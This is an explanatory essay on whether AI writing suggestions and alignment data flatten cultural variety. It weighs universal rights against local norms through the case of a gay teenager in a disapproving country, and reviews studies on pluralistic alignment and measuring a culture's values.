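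Texts written with suggestions also lost detail. One participant without suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. The 36 Indians with suggestions wrote three essays about sushi and the 24 without wrote none, but three essays are too few to show a change in taste.

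Agarwal and colleagues treated every pair of texts as a separate observation, although the same 53 people wrote the texts in all 2,784 pairs of the unaided comparison, so their significance tests overstate the certainty. GPT-4o also supplied about half of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted texts, so those texts would resemble each other whether or not the people had changed. The experiment shows that suggestions make writing more alike while people use them, but not that people write or think differently afterwards.

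### When local norms conflict with general ones

If models do push users toward one outlook, a developer still has to decide which values to put in the data instead. Attitudes to homosexuality are a hard case, because majorities in many countries tell pollsters that it is wrong. Suppose 80 percent of people in one such country say so, and a developer is preparing alignment data in the country's main language.

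Many requests cause no conflict. If a student asks what most people in the country think, the model should report survey results. If a man asks whether he can safely introduce his boyfriend to his parents, he needs accurate information about local families and law. Conflict arises when a 16-year-old writes that he is gay and asks whether something is wrong with him.

One view is that the data should teach a shared core of rights in every language. Rights matter most to people whom a majority would vote against, and the boy did not choose the country he was born in. Part of his question is medical, and the evidence that he isn't ill is the same everywhere. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes the medical version of this view, that the language of a question shouldn't change the answer, along with the opposing view that answers should reflect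 ideas of illness and healing in the culture of that language.

The difficulty is that companies in a few countries currently write the core. A short core is easier to defend than a long one, because their list can grow from protection against persecution to preferences about parenting or office manners. Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa told the magazine Rest of World that the question is "who gets to define what counts as a safety problem". She said that large technology firms focus on risks such as bioweapons and pay less attention to discrimination and language failures, as Werdmuller (2026) reports in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*.

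Others would defer to communities, because people who live under a norm know what it protects and face the consequences of breaking it, while a foreign company has no mandate to change it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) argues that alignment training seeks consistency across cultures and so reduces the variation that might make a model's moral reasoning "locally legitimate". A country could also choose its norms openly, as the Swiss team did with the Apertus charter.

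This argument is strong for condolences, forms of address and duties to parents, where outsiders often mistake a difference for a fault. It is weaker in the boy's case, because he belongs to the community too. If developers make the data follow the view of the 80 percent, they side with some members against others on a matter that affects the boy far more than the majority.

A third approach, pluralistic alignment, is for models to represent several views instead of one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024:

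- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. The boy would read that many people around him disapprove and that others, including doctors, see nothing wrong. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, so this form needs a shared core of its own.
- A steerable model takes on the perspective a user asks for. This suits a novelist or a priest, but the boy hasn't asked for a perspective, and a model that guessed one from his language would usually give him the majority's.
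- A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in the population do. This is useful for simulating a survey. In a private conversation, it would tell four out of five such boys that something is wrong with them.

Current models are also poor at switching between countries' views. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), telling a model which country to represent moved its answers only part of the way toward that country's position, and the answers varied much less than people's did.

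The strongest approach probably combines a few core norms that protect people from harm and contempt, deference to local cultures on the many norms that threaten nobody, and an honest account of local disagreement. It would give the boy a kind and medically accurate answer and warn him about the risks where he lives. Some people in his country would still see that answer as an imposition.

### Who speaks for a divided country

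Deference also requires someone to say what the community's norms are. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies how the choice of respondents, situations and evidence changes the norms identified. Its dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in value questionnaires, picked realistic situations they thought revealed their culture's values, ranked the values that should guide a response, and wrote the response. They did this once for their own views and once for what they believed their community expected.

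On one questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Smaller groups differ more by chance, so the real gap within cultures may be narrower. People's own values also differed from those they thought their community held. For example, if many people in a country accept gay neighbours but assume that others don't, a developer who asks only about community expectations will record more hostility than there is. When models simulated members of a culture, their answers were mostly closer to what people thought their community expected than to people's own views, and closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older adults.

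Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed independence in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but independence outweighed conformity in questions about personal life (0.361 against 0.115). A person might therefore oppose legalizing same-sex marriage and still want a gay brother to live as he chooses. A survey question about whether homosexuality is "justified" can't separate that person's legal view from their personal one.

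Yao and colleagues examined the reasons PRISM's participants gave for their ratings and found that only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. Someone who prefers a reply may just find it clearer, so preference pairs are weak evidence of what a community believes. People can also make the same decision because of different values. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, one for the sake of accuracy and the other for public order.

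The participants' ranked values are better evidence, but which values people chose seems to matter more than their exact order. A model judge found that responses fitted the values 95.3 percent of the time, and still did 84.5 percent of the time after the researchers swapped the top two. The results come from four Asian cultures, and the team doesn't claim that its samples match national populations. It also discarded questions on which models gave similar answers for different cultures, so the study could miss topics on which people disagree but models don't.

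### What evidence can settle

Better experiments would do more than better arguments to settle several of these disputes. To learn whether models express a narrower range of views than people, researchers could have people answer the same prompts under supervision, so that they can't use a chatbot. To learn whether shared teacher models cause the narrowness, they could train copies of one model on answers from a single teacher, from several teachers and from human speakers, then compare the copies' opinions on topics missing from the training data. To learn whether using models changes how people write, they could give writers model suggestions for several months, then remove the suggestions and compare the writers' later work with that of people who never had them.

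Researchers can also measure how divided a country is by asking people privately about their own views and their neighbours'. They can study how a model's different answers affect gay teenagers, and whether the teenagers' parents stop using a model that contradicts them.

None of this would settle whether a majority's view should affect what a model tells the boy at all. Someone who believes that his rights don't depend on a vote would give him the same answer whether 80 percent disapproved or 20 percent did, while someone who believes that a community may set its own moral standards would not. A better survey gives neither of them a reason to change their mind. Developers can't avoid the choice by leaving his question out of the data, because the model would then answer it using what it learned from pretraining and its teachers.
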